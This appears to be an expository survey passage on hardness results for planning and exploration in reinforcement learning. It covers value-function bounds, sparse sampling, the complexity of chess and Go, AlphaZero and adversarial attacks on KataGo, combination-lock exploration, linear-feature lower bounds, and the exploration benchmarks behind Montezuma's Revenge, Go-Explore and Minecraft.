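Each tenfold reduction in the value function's error shortens the search needed by 45 steps, until one step is enough. A good value function therefore replaces the deep part of the search tree, which takes the most computation.

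The guarantee depends on the largest error in any state, so an estimate that is excellent almost everywhere but badly wrong in one state has a large e. It also requires an exact model. Under the one-step bound in *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), an agent can lose up to 4.2 of the 20 points if the model's rewards and transition probabilities are off by 0.01, even with a perfect value function. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) extends the analysis to deeper searches, with separate terms for errors in the model, the value estimate and the search itself.

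### Sampling without an estimate

Kearns and colleagues asked how well an agent can plan without a value estimate in an MDP with too many states to list. Their planner, sparse sampling, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a random next state and a reward. From the current state, it calls the simulator C times for each action. It does the same from every state it reaches, down to depth H, and gives the states at depth H a value of zero. Then it works back up, averaging over the samples for each action and taking the maximum over the actions.

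With k actions, the running time is proportional to (kC)ᴴ and does not depend on the number of states, which may be infinite. A small sample gives poor estimates of the probabilities of the next states, but the planner only needs their average value, which C samples estimate about equally well whether there are a thousand possible next states or infinitely many.

The exponent H makes the running time impractical. For two actions, rewards of at most 1, a discount factor of 0.95 and an allowed loss of one point, the theorem sets H at 203 and C at about 10¹³, so a single decision takes more than 10²⁷⁰⁰ steps. Kearns and colleagues reduced the running time to about its square root by sampling less at deeper levels, but that is still more than 10¹³⁰⁰ steps.

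Some planning problems require exponentially many simulator calls. Kearns and colleagues describe an MDP shaped like a tree, in which the agent goes left or right at every step and one randomly chosen leaf gives a reward. The simulator returns zero everywhere else, so a planner can do no better than try leaves until it finds the right one. With 40 levels, there are about 1.1 trillion leaves. If the reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.95, missing it lowers the agent's return by about 0.13. This lower bound counts simulator calls, so it would hold even if P equalled NP. *Graph Sparse Sampling* (2026) still describes the exponential bound as tight in the worst case when a planner has only a black-box simulator.

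With a value estimate accurate to within 0.06 in every state of this tree, the agent would reach the prize by looking one step ahead at a time. Kearns and colleagues mention that a planner can use such an estimate in place of the zeros at the bottom of its search, and *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (2025) gives the recursion in that form. But nobody could train the estimate for this tree without first finding the leaf that holds the prize.

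### Chess and Go on boards of any size

Chess and Go are good tests of learned estimates because their rules supply an exact model and theorists know how hard perfect play is on an n × n board. The problem is to decide whether the player to move can force a win from a given position. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980) proved that this is PSPACE-hard for Go. *Computing a perfect strategy for nxn chess requires time exponential in n* (Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981) proved that it is EXPTIME-complete for chess, and Robson (1983) proved the same for Go. Since P differs from EXPTIME, no polynomial-time program can solve the problem for every position on every board.

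These proofs require games that can last exponentially many moves, so they depend on the details of the rules. Fraenkel and Lichtenstein left out the rule that lets a player claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move. Such a rule makes games much shorter, which puts the problem in PSPACE. Robson used the Japanese ko rule, which forbids immediately retaking a stone but allows longer cycles. Many Go programs instead use a superko rule, which forbids repeating any earlier board position, and Robson's theorem does not cover that rule.

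None of this applies directly to the boards people use. Go on a 19 × 19 board has about 10¹⁷² positions, so a finite table could list the correct move for each. Nobody could build that table, but the theorem does not rule out a short program that gives the same answers. Fraenkel warns against inferring difficulty from the number of possible moves, and gives nim as an example. In nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one heap, and whoever takes the last object wins. Nim with moderately large heaps has more possible moves than chess, yet perfect play follows a simple rule. If the heap sizes are written in binary, the player to move loses against correct play exactly when every column contains an even number of ones. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 are 011, 101 and 110, so the player to move loses. Fraenkel suggests that chess might also have an easy strategy that nobody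 has found.

### AlphaZero's loop

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced AlphaZero, a program that starts from random play and is given only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's result.

A tree search like that of the POMDP planner POMCP uses both of the network's outputs. On each walk down the tree, it gives a rarely tried move a larger bonus if the network rates that move highly. When it reaches a new position, it adds the network's estimate of the result to the averages along the path instead of playing the game to its end. After a set number of these walks, called visits, the program plays a move that the search favoured.

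The program plays both sides of millions of games in this way. Training then adjusts the network to bring its move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its estimate closer to the game's actual result. The search's choices are usually better than the network's first guesses because the search looks ahead. The improved network makes the next search better. This loop resembles value iteration, with a network in place of the table of states.

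AlphaZero reached superhuman play in chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go within 24 hours and beat a leading program in each. According to *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it needed about 20 million games to become superhuman at chess and about 44 million to beat Stockfish, the best chess program of the time. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that only the method is general, since a network trained on chess or shogi cannot play Go well.

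AlphaZero's results are scores against other players, so they don't show how close it comes to perfect play. The look-ahead bound does not help much, because nobody can measure e without knowing the perfect value of every position, and because board games have no discounting. With γ = 1, a deeper search does not lower the bound on the loss unless it reaches the end of the game. If the network's estimate of the winning probability is never off by more than 0.01, the possible losses over 100 decisions add up to 100 × 2 × 0.01 = 2. A probability cannot exceed 1, so this bound gives no useful guarantee. AlphaZero plays well because its errors are small, or cancel, in the positions its games reach.

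### Training as precomputation

Self-play training is a very large computation that programmers run once. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses an AlphaZero-style loop. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) puts the training of KataGo's strongest network at the time at more than 15,000 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 1.3 billion seconds. If the network later chooses a billion moves, that averages 1.3 seconds of training per move.

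Some hardness results are weaker under this accounting. The EXPTIME theorem applies only to a single program that handles every board size. It does not rule out a separate network for each size that is small enough to run fast, however long it trained. Nobody has proved that such networks cannot play perfectly. If they could play n × n chess perfectly for every n, then by a theorem of Albert Meyer EXP would equal Σ₂ᵖ, which theorists think unlikely. With precomputation, the hardness result is therefore conditional rather than certain, much like the 1987 result on precomputed policies for hidden states.

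Precomputation is worthwhile when its results can be reused, as the tree with one rewarded leaf shows. Finding the leaf takes up to a trillion calls, but the path to it can be stored in 40 binary digits and followed on every later visit without searching again. If the reward moves to a new random leaf before each visit, the stored path is useless and the lower bound applies again in full. Chess and Go suit training because the rules never change and good judgement in one position carries over to many others. How far it carries over is an empirical question, and most of the evidence comes from KataGo.

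### Positions that self-play missed

Wang and colleagues trained programs, called adversaries, solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. An adversary could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights, and during games it could only place stones or pass. The first adversary used 0.13% as much training compute as KataGo and won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search. It got KataGo to pass too early, when the official count favoured the adversary. Wang and colleagues then prohibited KataGo from making such passes, and the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

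Repeating the attack against the patched program produced an adversary that worked differently. The adversary gets KataGo to surround one of the adversary's groups with a large ring of connected stones, then captures the ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The error of the value estimate in these positions is close to the largest possible.

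The adversary beat KataGo in all 1,048 games when KataGo did not search. It won 97.3% of games when KataGo searched 4,096 visits per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best humans. It still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits, a search that takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% as much compute as training KataGo. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned the method from the game records and won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot under standard conditions. He also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start.

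Wang and colleagues found that KataGo misjudges rings of stones. Self-play almost never produced such positions, so its network learned a rule for judging groups that fails on them. The researchers had expected weak spots because optimal play in Go is intractable, but this weakness has little to do with that. Amateurs easily beat the adversary that exploits it, and a beginner can learn to defend a ring.

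### Attempts at defence

From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its training games from positions with such rings. This stopped the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 network that used only 32 visits. After further training against the new networks, the adversary won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks and two more defences. In one, they trained the adversary and KataGo against each other in turn for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small areas, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table gives the results of new or retrained attacks with rings, including figures from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

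| KataGo-based network under attack | Visits per move | Games the attacker won |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2022, no ring positions in training | 4,096 | 97.3% |
| 2022, no ring positions in training | 10,000,000 | 72% |
| May 2023, some ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023, some ring positions | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023, more ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, more ring positions | 65,536 | 27% |
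| May 2024, more ring positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rows do not form a trend, because the attackers differ and had different amounts of training. Some samples are small, including 50 games at ten million visits and 40 games at 100,000 visits. But every network lost a substantial share of its games at search budgets far above 64 visits, which Tseng and colleagues treat as the threshold for superhuman play.

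Search helps in some cases. Tseng and colleagues trained an adversary from an early checkpoint, using less than 5% of the computation used to train the nine-round network it attacked. The adversary won 81% of games when that network used 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. Another attack, which needed no ring, made the December 2023 network give away two stones in a position where the superko rule then stopped it from recapturing. It won 91% of games at 512 visits and also became weaker with more search.

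In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer pointed out that most of the new attacks, including the one on the transformer, still rely on rings. The known weakness is therefore fairly narrow, but training on many examples of it has not removed it. The variants look nearly the same to a person, but a network that has learned to handle one size or shape of ring may fail on the next. Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as training against them. They think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program safe, though nobody has shown this.

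The weakness may still exist in 2026. In August, 凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported a claim by Ke Jie, a former world champion who lost to AlphaGo. He said that people can beat the best Go programs by playing chaotic, apparently senseless moves, even after giving the programs a nine-stone head start. The report does not specify the network, search budget or number of games, so it is much weaker evidence than the measurements up to May 2024.

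In ordinary play, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone handicap, worth about 18 points, according to The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026). Some analysts had thought a human might need six stones. KataGo could reportedly consider 26,000 variations in 20 seconds, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match*. Shin thought its weakness was that it takes no desperate risks when behind. This fits its training, since a program that learns by playing itself gains little from setting traps that only a weaker opponent would fall into.

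Before the match, Shin said that humans "simply cannot beat AI in an even game" (Son, *World No. 1 Go player Shin Jin-seo falls to KataGo*). After winning, he said he still could not be confident of beating KataGo consistently with a two-stone handicap.

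## Exploration in an unknown environment: the combination lock

The planners described so far start with a complete model of their problem, or at least a simulator of it. An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to find out by trial what its actions do. Moitra's *Algorithmic Aspects of Reinforcement Learning I* separates planning, which requires computation, from learning, which requires interactions with the environment. Sample complexity is the number of trials an agent needs to find a good policy.

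Planning can be hard even when the environment is known, and exploration can be hard even when planning is easy. In the POMDPs that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis built from quantified formulas, the agent knows the full model, but computing the best policy is PSPACE-hard. In a combination lock, anyone who knows the mechanism can read off the right actions, so all the difficulty lies in discovering it.

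### Twenty positions and two buttons

A combination lock is an environment that gives a reward only if every action in a long sequence is correct. Suppose the lock has 20 positions and the agent starts each episode at the first. At each position, one of two buttons moves the agent forward and the other ends the episode. Pressing the correct button at the last position earns one point, and no other action earns anything.

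An agent that presses buttons at random gets all 20 right with probability 1/2²⁰, so it needs 1,048,576 episodes on average to earn its first point. An agent that recognises its position and remembers what each button did needs at most 21. It repeats the presses that worked until it reaches a position with an untested button, and then presses that button. It presses the wrong button at most once at each position, so at most 20 episodes fail before the lock opens. With 40 positions, the random agent needs about 1.1 trillion episodes on average, and the systematic agent needs at most 41.

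Whitehead (1991), in *Complexity and Cooperation in Q-Learning*, analysed how long random exploration takes. Q-learning keeps an estimated value for each state-action pair and updates an estimate after every step. If all the estimates start at zero and only reaching the goal gives a reward, they stay at zero until the agent first reaches the goal, so the agent has no reason to prefer any action. Whitehead found that this search can take time exponential in the depth of the state space. With faster feedback or experience from other sources, the time was at most linear in the number of states.

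Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that the learner does not need such help if the task's representation or the starting estimates are changed in a simple way. One such change, which they analysed in *The Effect of Representation and Knowledge on Goal-Directed Exploration with Reinforcement-Learning Algorithms* (1996), is to give the agent a negative reward for every action. The estimate for an action it has tried then falls below zero, while untried actions stay at zero, so an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate will turn to untried actions. Keeping track of what it has tried in this way makes the lock easy for the agent, although the lock remains hard to solve by random exploration.

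According to *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL* (2023), reinforcement learning with neural networks often relies on random exploration despite its exponential worst case. This can work partly because many environments give intermediate rewards. If the lock gave a small reward after every fifth correct press, a random agent that remembered its successes would need about 32 tries for each block of five presses, or 128 in total.

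### Optimism about the unfamiliar

In the lock, one press reveals what a button does. If outcomes are random, the agent has to try each action many times in each state to estimate the probabilities. Moitra credits Kearns and Singh (2002) with the first proof that an agent can still find a near-optimal policy in polynomial time and polynomially many trials, provided the states can be listed. Their algorithm builds a model of the states the agent knows well, then chooses between following the best policy in that model and looking for new states. According to the web page *Reinforcement learning sample complexity analysis*, Brafman and Tennenholtz reached the same result by optimising observed rewards plus uncertainty.

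To see why optimism works, suppose the agent treats a state-action pair as familiar after m trials, and plans as if every unfamiliar pair led to the highest possible reward. Apart from small errors about familiar pairs, the reward it predicts for its plan is then at least the true optimum. Suppose the total reward per episode is between 0 and 1, and call an episode poor if the plan's expected reward is at least ε below the optimum. The model can be badly wrong only about unfamiliar pairs, so in a poor episode the agent must meet one with probability of about ε or more. With S states and A actions, it can make at most S × A × m such visits before every pair is familiar, so on average it has at most about SAm/ε poor episodes. With 20 states, two actions, 100 trials per pair and ε = 0.1, that is 40,000. A larger problem needs a larger m for the same accuracy, but m grows only polynomially.

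Many later algorithms instead add a bonus to the reward that shrinks as the agent visits a state more often. *End-to-End Efficient RL for Linear Bellman Complete MDPs with Deterministic Transitions* (Mhammedi, Rakhlin and Okolo, 2026) describes this approach as computationally efficient when the states can be listed. The agent must be able to recognise states it has visited before. A robot with a camera may never record exactly the same image twice, so if it treated each image as a state, every state would seem new.

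### A lock that shows no progress

Now suppose the wrong button moves the agent to a dead-end copy of the next position instead of ending the episode. The copy looks the same as the real position, and every button there leads to further dead ends. The lock now has 40 states, two for each step. The agent learns only at the end whether the whole sequence was right, so it can no longer test one button at a time. If it tries a different sequence in each episode, it needs about half a million episodes on average and a million in the worst case.

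Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), in *PAC Reinforcement Learning with Rich Observations*, proved that for H steps and K actions there are POMDPs with only 2H states in which any algorithm needs on the order of Kᴴ/ε² episodes to get within ε of the best policy with probability above 2/3. The factor 1/ε² arises because rewards are random. If the right sequence is rewarded with probability 0.6 and every other sequence with probability 0.5, the agent needs on the order of 100 episodes to judge a sequence. The bound is on the number of episodes, so unlimited computing power would not lower it.

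The agent still needs an exponential amount of exploration if it only has to match the best policy that reacts to the latest signal alone, or if it has a list of candidate value functions that includes the correct one. Krishnamurthy and colleagues removed this requirement by assuming that the latest signal determines the value of each action, that the list of candidates contains the correct function, and that actions have no random effects on the state. The hidden lock violates the first assumption because a real position and its dead-end copy give the same signal but have different values. The shared signal also means that the lock has no observability.

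Under all three assumptions, their algorithm needs on the order of

M × K² × H⁶ × log N / ε³

episodes, where M is the largest number of hidden states at any step and N is the number of candidate functions. For M = 2, K = 2 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants and the logarithm, this is more than 2ᴴ/ε² until the horizon reaches 38 steps. The guarantee is therefore an improvement only for long tasks. The algorithm also has to go through all the candidate functions, so it saves trials but not computation.

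### Known features and unknown weights

An agent that cannot visit every state has to generalise from the states it has seen. One simple way is to assume that the optimal value of each action is a weighted sum of d known features of the state and action. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári (2020) proved in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions* that even under this assumption, an agent with a simulator may need a number of trials exponential in d or in the horizon. In ordinary linear regression, d well-chosen exact measurements are enough to determine d weights.

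Regression fails because the agent cannot measure optimal values directly. The reward it collects after an action also depends on its later actions, and it does not yet know how to choose those well.

Weisz and colleagues hid one good action among very many. At most d directions in d dimensions can be exactly perpendicular, but exponentially many can be nearly so. With 16,000 dimensions, for example, there are at least e²⁰, or about 485 million, directions of which no two overlap by more than 0.1 (an overlap of 1 means they coincide). The proof uses one of these directions as the features of each action and points the unknown weights in the direction of the secret good one. The weighted sum is therefore large for that action and small for all the others.

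At the start, the secret action gives a large reward and ends the game. Any other action leads one level down, where the secret action is still available but its reward is at least about 4.5 times smaller. At the bottom of 20 levels, the other actions give a nonzero reward with a probability of at most about one in ten trillion. A planner that has not tried the secret action will therefore almost certainly see only zero rewards.

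If the planner makes 121 million queries, a quarter of the number of actions, in a decoy environment with no secret action, then it tries some action with probability at most 1/4. In the environment where that action is the secret one, the planner's observations hardly change until it tries the action. It therefore misses the action with probability at least about 9/16, and then has no good way to choose its first move. So a planner that usually chooses well needs more than 30 million queries on average in at least one of these environments, although there are only about 16,000 unknown weights.

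The construction depends on random rewards and an exponential number of actions. Weisz and colleagues cite a 2013 result that in fully deterministic environments of this kind, an agent can learn while acting suboptimally in at most d episodes. With a fixed number of actions, polynomially many trials are enough, but the computation can still be hard.

### Enough data but too much computation

Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2022), in *Computational-Statistical Gaps in Reinforcement Learning*, studied environments with deterministic transitions and two or three actions, in which the optimal values of states and of actions are both weighted sums of d known features. Earlier work had shown that an agent needs only polynomially many samples to find a good policy in these environments. Kane and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can find one unless NP = RP.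 RP is the class of yes-or-no problems that a randomised polynomial-time algorithm can solve without ever wrongly answering yes, and theorists believe it is smaller than NP.

The proof starts from a formula with v variables, three variables per clause and at most one satisfying assignment. Each state of the environment contains a complete assignment. The agent sees the first clause that this assignment makes false, and each of its three actions flips one of the clause's variables. The satisfying assignment, if there is one, makes that clause true, so it differs from the current assignment in at least one of the three variables. At least one action therefore brings the agent a step closer to the solution, and an agent that always chose correctly would reach it within v steps. There it gets a reward with high probability. An agent that doesn't reach the solution can get a reward only after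 an enormous number of steps, H, and then only with a tiny probability.

The optimal value of a state is

(1 − (l + D)/(H + v))ʳ,

where l is the number of steps taken, D is the number of variables that differ from the solution, and r is a whole number chosen in the proof, with H = vʳ. Because D is a linear function of the unknown solution, the formula expands into a weighted sum of at most 2vʳ terms. The features depend only on the current assignment and the number of steps, and the weights depend only on the solution. With 20 variables and r = 2, there are at most 800 features.

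The agent's problem is therefore exactly linear, and polynomially many samples contain enough information to find a good policy. But a fast algorithm for finding that policy from the samples would also find the formula's satisfying assignment. Valiant and Vazirani proved in 1985 that knowing a formula has at most one solution does not make it easy to solve.

The theorem does not show that problems of practical size are hard. To rule out an algorithm whose running time is proportional to d, the proof sets r = 8. A formula with 20 variables, which a laptop can solve by trying every assignment, then becomes an environment with up to 51 billion features.

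A follow-up, *Exponential Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Kane, Lovett and colleagues, 2023), proves a lower bound that is exponential in the number of features and the horizon, but it assumes a version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis for randomised algorithms. This assumption is stronger than the original hypothesis, so OpenAI's claimed refutation of the original would undermine it too.

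Later work has looked for extra structure that makes the computation easy. If the values of *every* policy are weighted sums of the features and the agent has a simulator, polynomial-time methods exist. *Computational Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Partial q^π-Realizability* (Karimi, 2025) requires this only for a limited set of policies, and proves that finding a near-optimal policy is NP-hard when the set consists of policies that always take the highest-scoring action.

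Mhammedi and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for problems with deterministic transitions in which one step of value iteration turns any weighted sum of the features into another such sum. Starting states and rewards can be random. Visit bonuses do not work in these problems because they are not weighted sums of the features. Choosing the most optimistic of all plausible value functions saves samples but requires solving difficult optimisation problems. The algorithm avoids both difficulties. For each step of the task, it finds at most d policies whose features can be combined to give those of any other policy, and estimates the weights from trials of these policies. If there are too many actions to list, it also needs a routine that finds the highest-scoring one. With random transitions, a 2024 method by Golowich and Moitra takes time exponential in the number of actions.

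### Exploring with a good predictor

Neural networks often learn to predict well, although theorists cannot prove that they will. Another approach is therefore to assume that the agent has an oracle, a subroutine that solves a given prediction problem, and ask whether the agent can then explore efficiently.

Much of this work concerns block MDPs, which have a small number of hidden states. Each observation, such as a camera image, can come from only one hidden state, but the agent does not know which. The number of trials the agent needs grows polynomially with the number of hidden states, the number of actions, and the logarithm of the number of candidate rules for inferring the state from an observation. The number of trials does not depend on how many different images there are.

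A natural oracle predicts a label, such as the future reward, from one observation. An agent that can explore efficiently can also be used to solve this prediction problem, so the oracle is no stronger than necessary. *Exploration is Harder than Prediction* (Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi, 2024) proves that the oracle is not sufficient for efficient exploration, under the cryptographic assumption that a certain noisy puzzle is hard to solve. The solver has to recover a secret string of bits from many answers, some of them wrong, about whether randomly chosen subsets of the bits contain an odd number of ones. For any polynomial factor, the paper constructs block MDPs in which exploring takes more computation than this kind of prediction by that factor.

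*Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025) identifies an oracle that is necessary and sufficient for exploring block MDPs, under a mild technical condition. The oracle predicts a label from a pair of observations. An agent can use it to estimate how likely an action is to lead from one observation to another, and so learn which observations belong to the same hidden state. If the agent can return to any observation it has already seen, as in a simulator that saves its state, an oracle that predicts from single observations is enough.

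| Environment | Can the agent return to earlier observations? | Oracle | Is the oracle sufficient? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Block MDP | no | label from one observation | no, under a cryptographic assumption |
| Block MDP | no | label from two observations | yes |
| Block MDP | yes | label from one observation | yes |
| Low-rank MDP | yes | counterpart of the one-observation oracle | no, under a cryptographic assumption |

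Low-rank MDPs are a broader class in which a small number of unknown features determine the transition probabilities. A block MDP is the special case where each observation can come from only one hidden state.

The number of oracle calls also matters, since in practice each one may require training a network. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Double Oracle Efficiency* (2026) describes a 2024 algorithm by Qian and others for MDPs whose states can be listed. Over T episodes, the algorithm makes on the order of H log log T calls to an oracle that estimates transition probabilities, and HS²A log log T calls to one that finds the best policy for a given model. With H = 20 steps, S = 20 states and A = 2 actions, HS²A is 16,000. Because this number grows with the square of the number of states, the method needs too many calls for large environments. The 2026 paper's goal is to find algorithms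 that need few calls to either oracle.

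## Hard-exploration games and what solved them

Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game from 1984, became the usual test of exploration for agents built on neural networks. The player moves through a series of chambers, collecting items such as keys and diamonds while avoiding traps and opponents. According to *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018), an agent that acts uniformly at random earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN), which combined Q-learning with a neural network, learned many Atari games from the screen image in 2015 but scored close to zero on Montezuma's Revenge. DQN explored by occasionally taking random actions, so it almost never found a reward to learn from.

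The game resembles a combination lock, but the lower bound for locks that show no progress does not apply. The screen shows which room the character is in and what it is carrying, so an agent can see how far it has come. The difficulty is keeping track of what it has already tried. Counting visits fails because screens, like a robot's camera images, rarely repeat exactly.

### Bonuses for unfamiliar screens

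*Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation* (2016) replaced visit counts with pseudo-counts, which it derived from a density model. This is a program that learns to give each screen a probability based on the screens it has seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model trains on it, and ρ′ the probability immediately afterwards. If these were ordinary frequencies, with n earlier visits among N screens, then ρ would be n/N and ρ′ would be (n + 1)/(N + 1). Solving the two equations for n gives

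n = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ).

If training on a screen once raises its probability from 0.02 to 0.03, the pseudo-count is about 2. If it raises the probability only to 0.0201, the pseudo-count is about 196, because the model has little left to learn about that screen. The agent's bonus shrinks as the pseudo-count grows. A screen that differs from familiar ones by a few pixels gets a high count even if the agent has never seen it. *Count-Based Exploration with Neural Density Models* (2017), which replaced the simple density model with neural networks, describes the earlier result as substantial progress on Montezuma's Revenge.

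*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) introduced a simpler measure of novelty. One neural network with fixed random weights turns each screen into a list of numbers. A second network learns to predict those numbers from the screens the agent visits. Its error is larger on screens unlike those it has trained on, so the error can serve as the bonus. The agent beat the average human score on Montezuma's Revenge and occasionally completed the first level. Burda and colleagues believed it was the first to beat that score without human demonstrations or access to the game's internal state.

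*Agent57* (2020) beat the human benchmark on all 57 games of the standard Atari set. Its agent learns a family of policies, ranging from mostly seeking novelty to mostly seeking points, and adjusts which ones it uses during training. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) lists Agent57's scores after 90 billion frames, or about 47 years of play at 60 frames per second.

The same paper introduced MEME, a successor to Agent57 that needs less experience. In the game Alien, after a billion frames, MEME scored about 83,700 points and Agent57 about 3,100. With 90 billion frames, Agent57 reached about 252,900, so the extra experience still helped in that game.

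These agents succeeded without the exhaustive search that the worst case requires. An Atari joystick allows 18 actions, so there are about 10¹²⁵ possible sequences of 100 actions, and 90 billion frames is a negligible fraction of that. Novelty bonuses worked because they reward progress that shows on the screen but not in the score. They would be useless in a lock whose real positions and dead-end copies look the same, because right and wrong presses would lead to equally familiar screens.

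### Returning to a saved state

An agent can also avoid needing a long sequence of lucky actions by starting closer to the reward. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* used a recording of one successful game and began each training episode from a selected state in it. If an agent started at the last position of a 20-position lock, then at the one before it, and so on, it would have to discover only one press at a time. This removes the exploration problem, but someone must already have solved the game, and the agent must be able to restore a saved state.

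*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) needs no demonstration. Its agent keeps an archive of the states it has visited, picks a promising one, returns to it without exploring on the way, and explores from there. An agent that explores at every step often dies before it gets back to the edge of the area it has explored.

Going back is easy if the game is deterministic, because the same actions always lead to the same place. Ecoffet and colleagues used this during exploration, then trained a policy by imitation to reproduce the solution reliably when the game was less predictable. Given some human knowledge about each game, Go-Explore averaged more than 650,000 points on Montezuma's Revenge and became the first algorithm to score above zero on Pitfall, another Atari game with very rare rewards.

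Go-Explore is consistent with the lower bounds because it changed the problem. The bounds for hidden locks assume that the agent starts each episode at the beginning and cannot recognise how far it has got, but Go-Explore could start from a saved state and recognise its progress. These advantages are realistic for software and simulated robots, whose state a programmer can save, but not for a robot in a building full of people.

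### Diamonds in Minecraft

Collecting a diamond in the video game Minecraft requires a long chain of steps, in which the player gathers wood and stone, makes a series of tools, smelts iron and digs deep underground. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which *Nature* published in 2025, introduced DreamerV3, the first algorithm to collect diamonds from scratch, without human recordings to learn from. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a neural network that predicts the results of the agent's actions, and improves its policy on sequences the model generates. It used the same settings on more than 150 tasks.

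The agent earned rewards for obtaining the items that lead up to a diamond, so it did not have to find the whole chain by luck. This has the same effect as rewarding every fifth correct press in the combination lock. The chain is still long, and *TransDreamerV3* (2025) notes that DreamerV3 solves the diamond task only occasionally.

*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor, Dreamer 4, which first learned from recordings of contractors playing the game and then practised inside its own world model. In tests, a sequence of prompts led it through the intermediate tasks. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of episodes and an iron pickaxe in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%, so only about one in 40 episodes with an iron pickaxe would have ended with a diamond. Although human data and intermediate prompts removed most of the exploration, the agent still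 struggled to complete a long task reliably.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, looked for a property of the environment that predicts when deep reinforcement learning with random exploration succeeds despite the exponential worst case.

They started from a deliberately simple algorithm called Greedy Over Random Policy, or GORP, for environments with deterministic transitions. At each step of the task, GORP tries every sequence of k actions and follows each one with m episodes of random play. It averages the rewards, fixes the action that looks best, and moves on to the next step. With A actions and T steps, this takes at most

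T × Aᵏ × m × T = T² × Aᴴ, where H = k + log_A(m),

because there are T decisions, Aᵏ sequences for each, m random continuations of each sequence, and at most T steps in each continuation. The effective horizon is the smallest H with which GORP has at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. It measures roughly how far ahead an agent has to search exhaustively before random play is a good enough guide to the rest.

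In the 20-position lock, looking one action ahead is enough in principle to find the right press. After the right first press, random play opens the lock with probability 1/524,288, and after the wrong one it never does. But the agent needs on the order of half a million random continuations to detect the difference, so the effective horizon is about 20, the full length of the task. If the lock also gives a small reward after every fifth correct press, about 30 continuations are enough and the effective horizon falls to about 6.

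To test the idea, Laidlaw and colleagues built a data set called BRIDGE from 155 deterministic versions of common benchmarks. It covers 67 Atari games, 55 levels from a set of generated games called Procgen, and 33 small grid worlds. They listed every state in each environment, up to tens of millions, which let them calculate exact values. They found that in about two thirds of the environments, an agent acts optimally if it always picks the action that would be best *if it played randomly afterwards*. The table compares this property with the results of PPO, a popular deep reinforcement learning algorithm.

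| Is the best action before random play always optimal? | PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps | PPO did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | 80 environments | 24 environments |
| No | 15 environments | 36 environments |

Predicting PPO's success from this property alone is correct in 116 of the 155 cases (75%), compared with 61% for always predicting success. One possible reason for the 24 failures in the first row is that the best action is better by too little for the agent to detect, as in the lock. The effective horizon accounts for this because it includes the number of random continuations.

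Bounds based on the effective horizon matched the performance of PPO and DQN better than earlier bounds on each of four measures, including correlation. They also predicted how much it helped to add intermediate rewards or to start from a policy that had learned from human data. Most environments in BRIDGE had an effective horizon far shorter than the actual one, so they lack the structure that makes the exponential bound apply, which is why deep reinforcement learning avoided it there. GORP found an optimal policy in fewer steps than DQN in more than half of the environments, which suggests that many benchmarks are easier than they look.

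The evidence is limited to 155 deterministic environments that last only 10 to 200 steps, in some cases because Laidlaw and colleagues shortened them to keep the number of states manageable. They also needed complete tables of states to calculate the effective horizon exactly. When a new task has too many states to list, researchers can use the effective horizon to explain afterwards why an agent succeeded, but it is harder to use it to predict success.

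### Starting from a pretrained model

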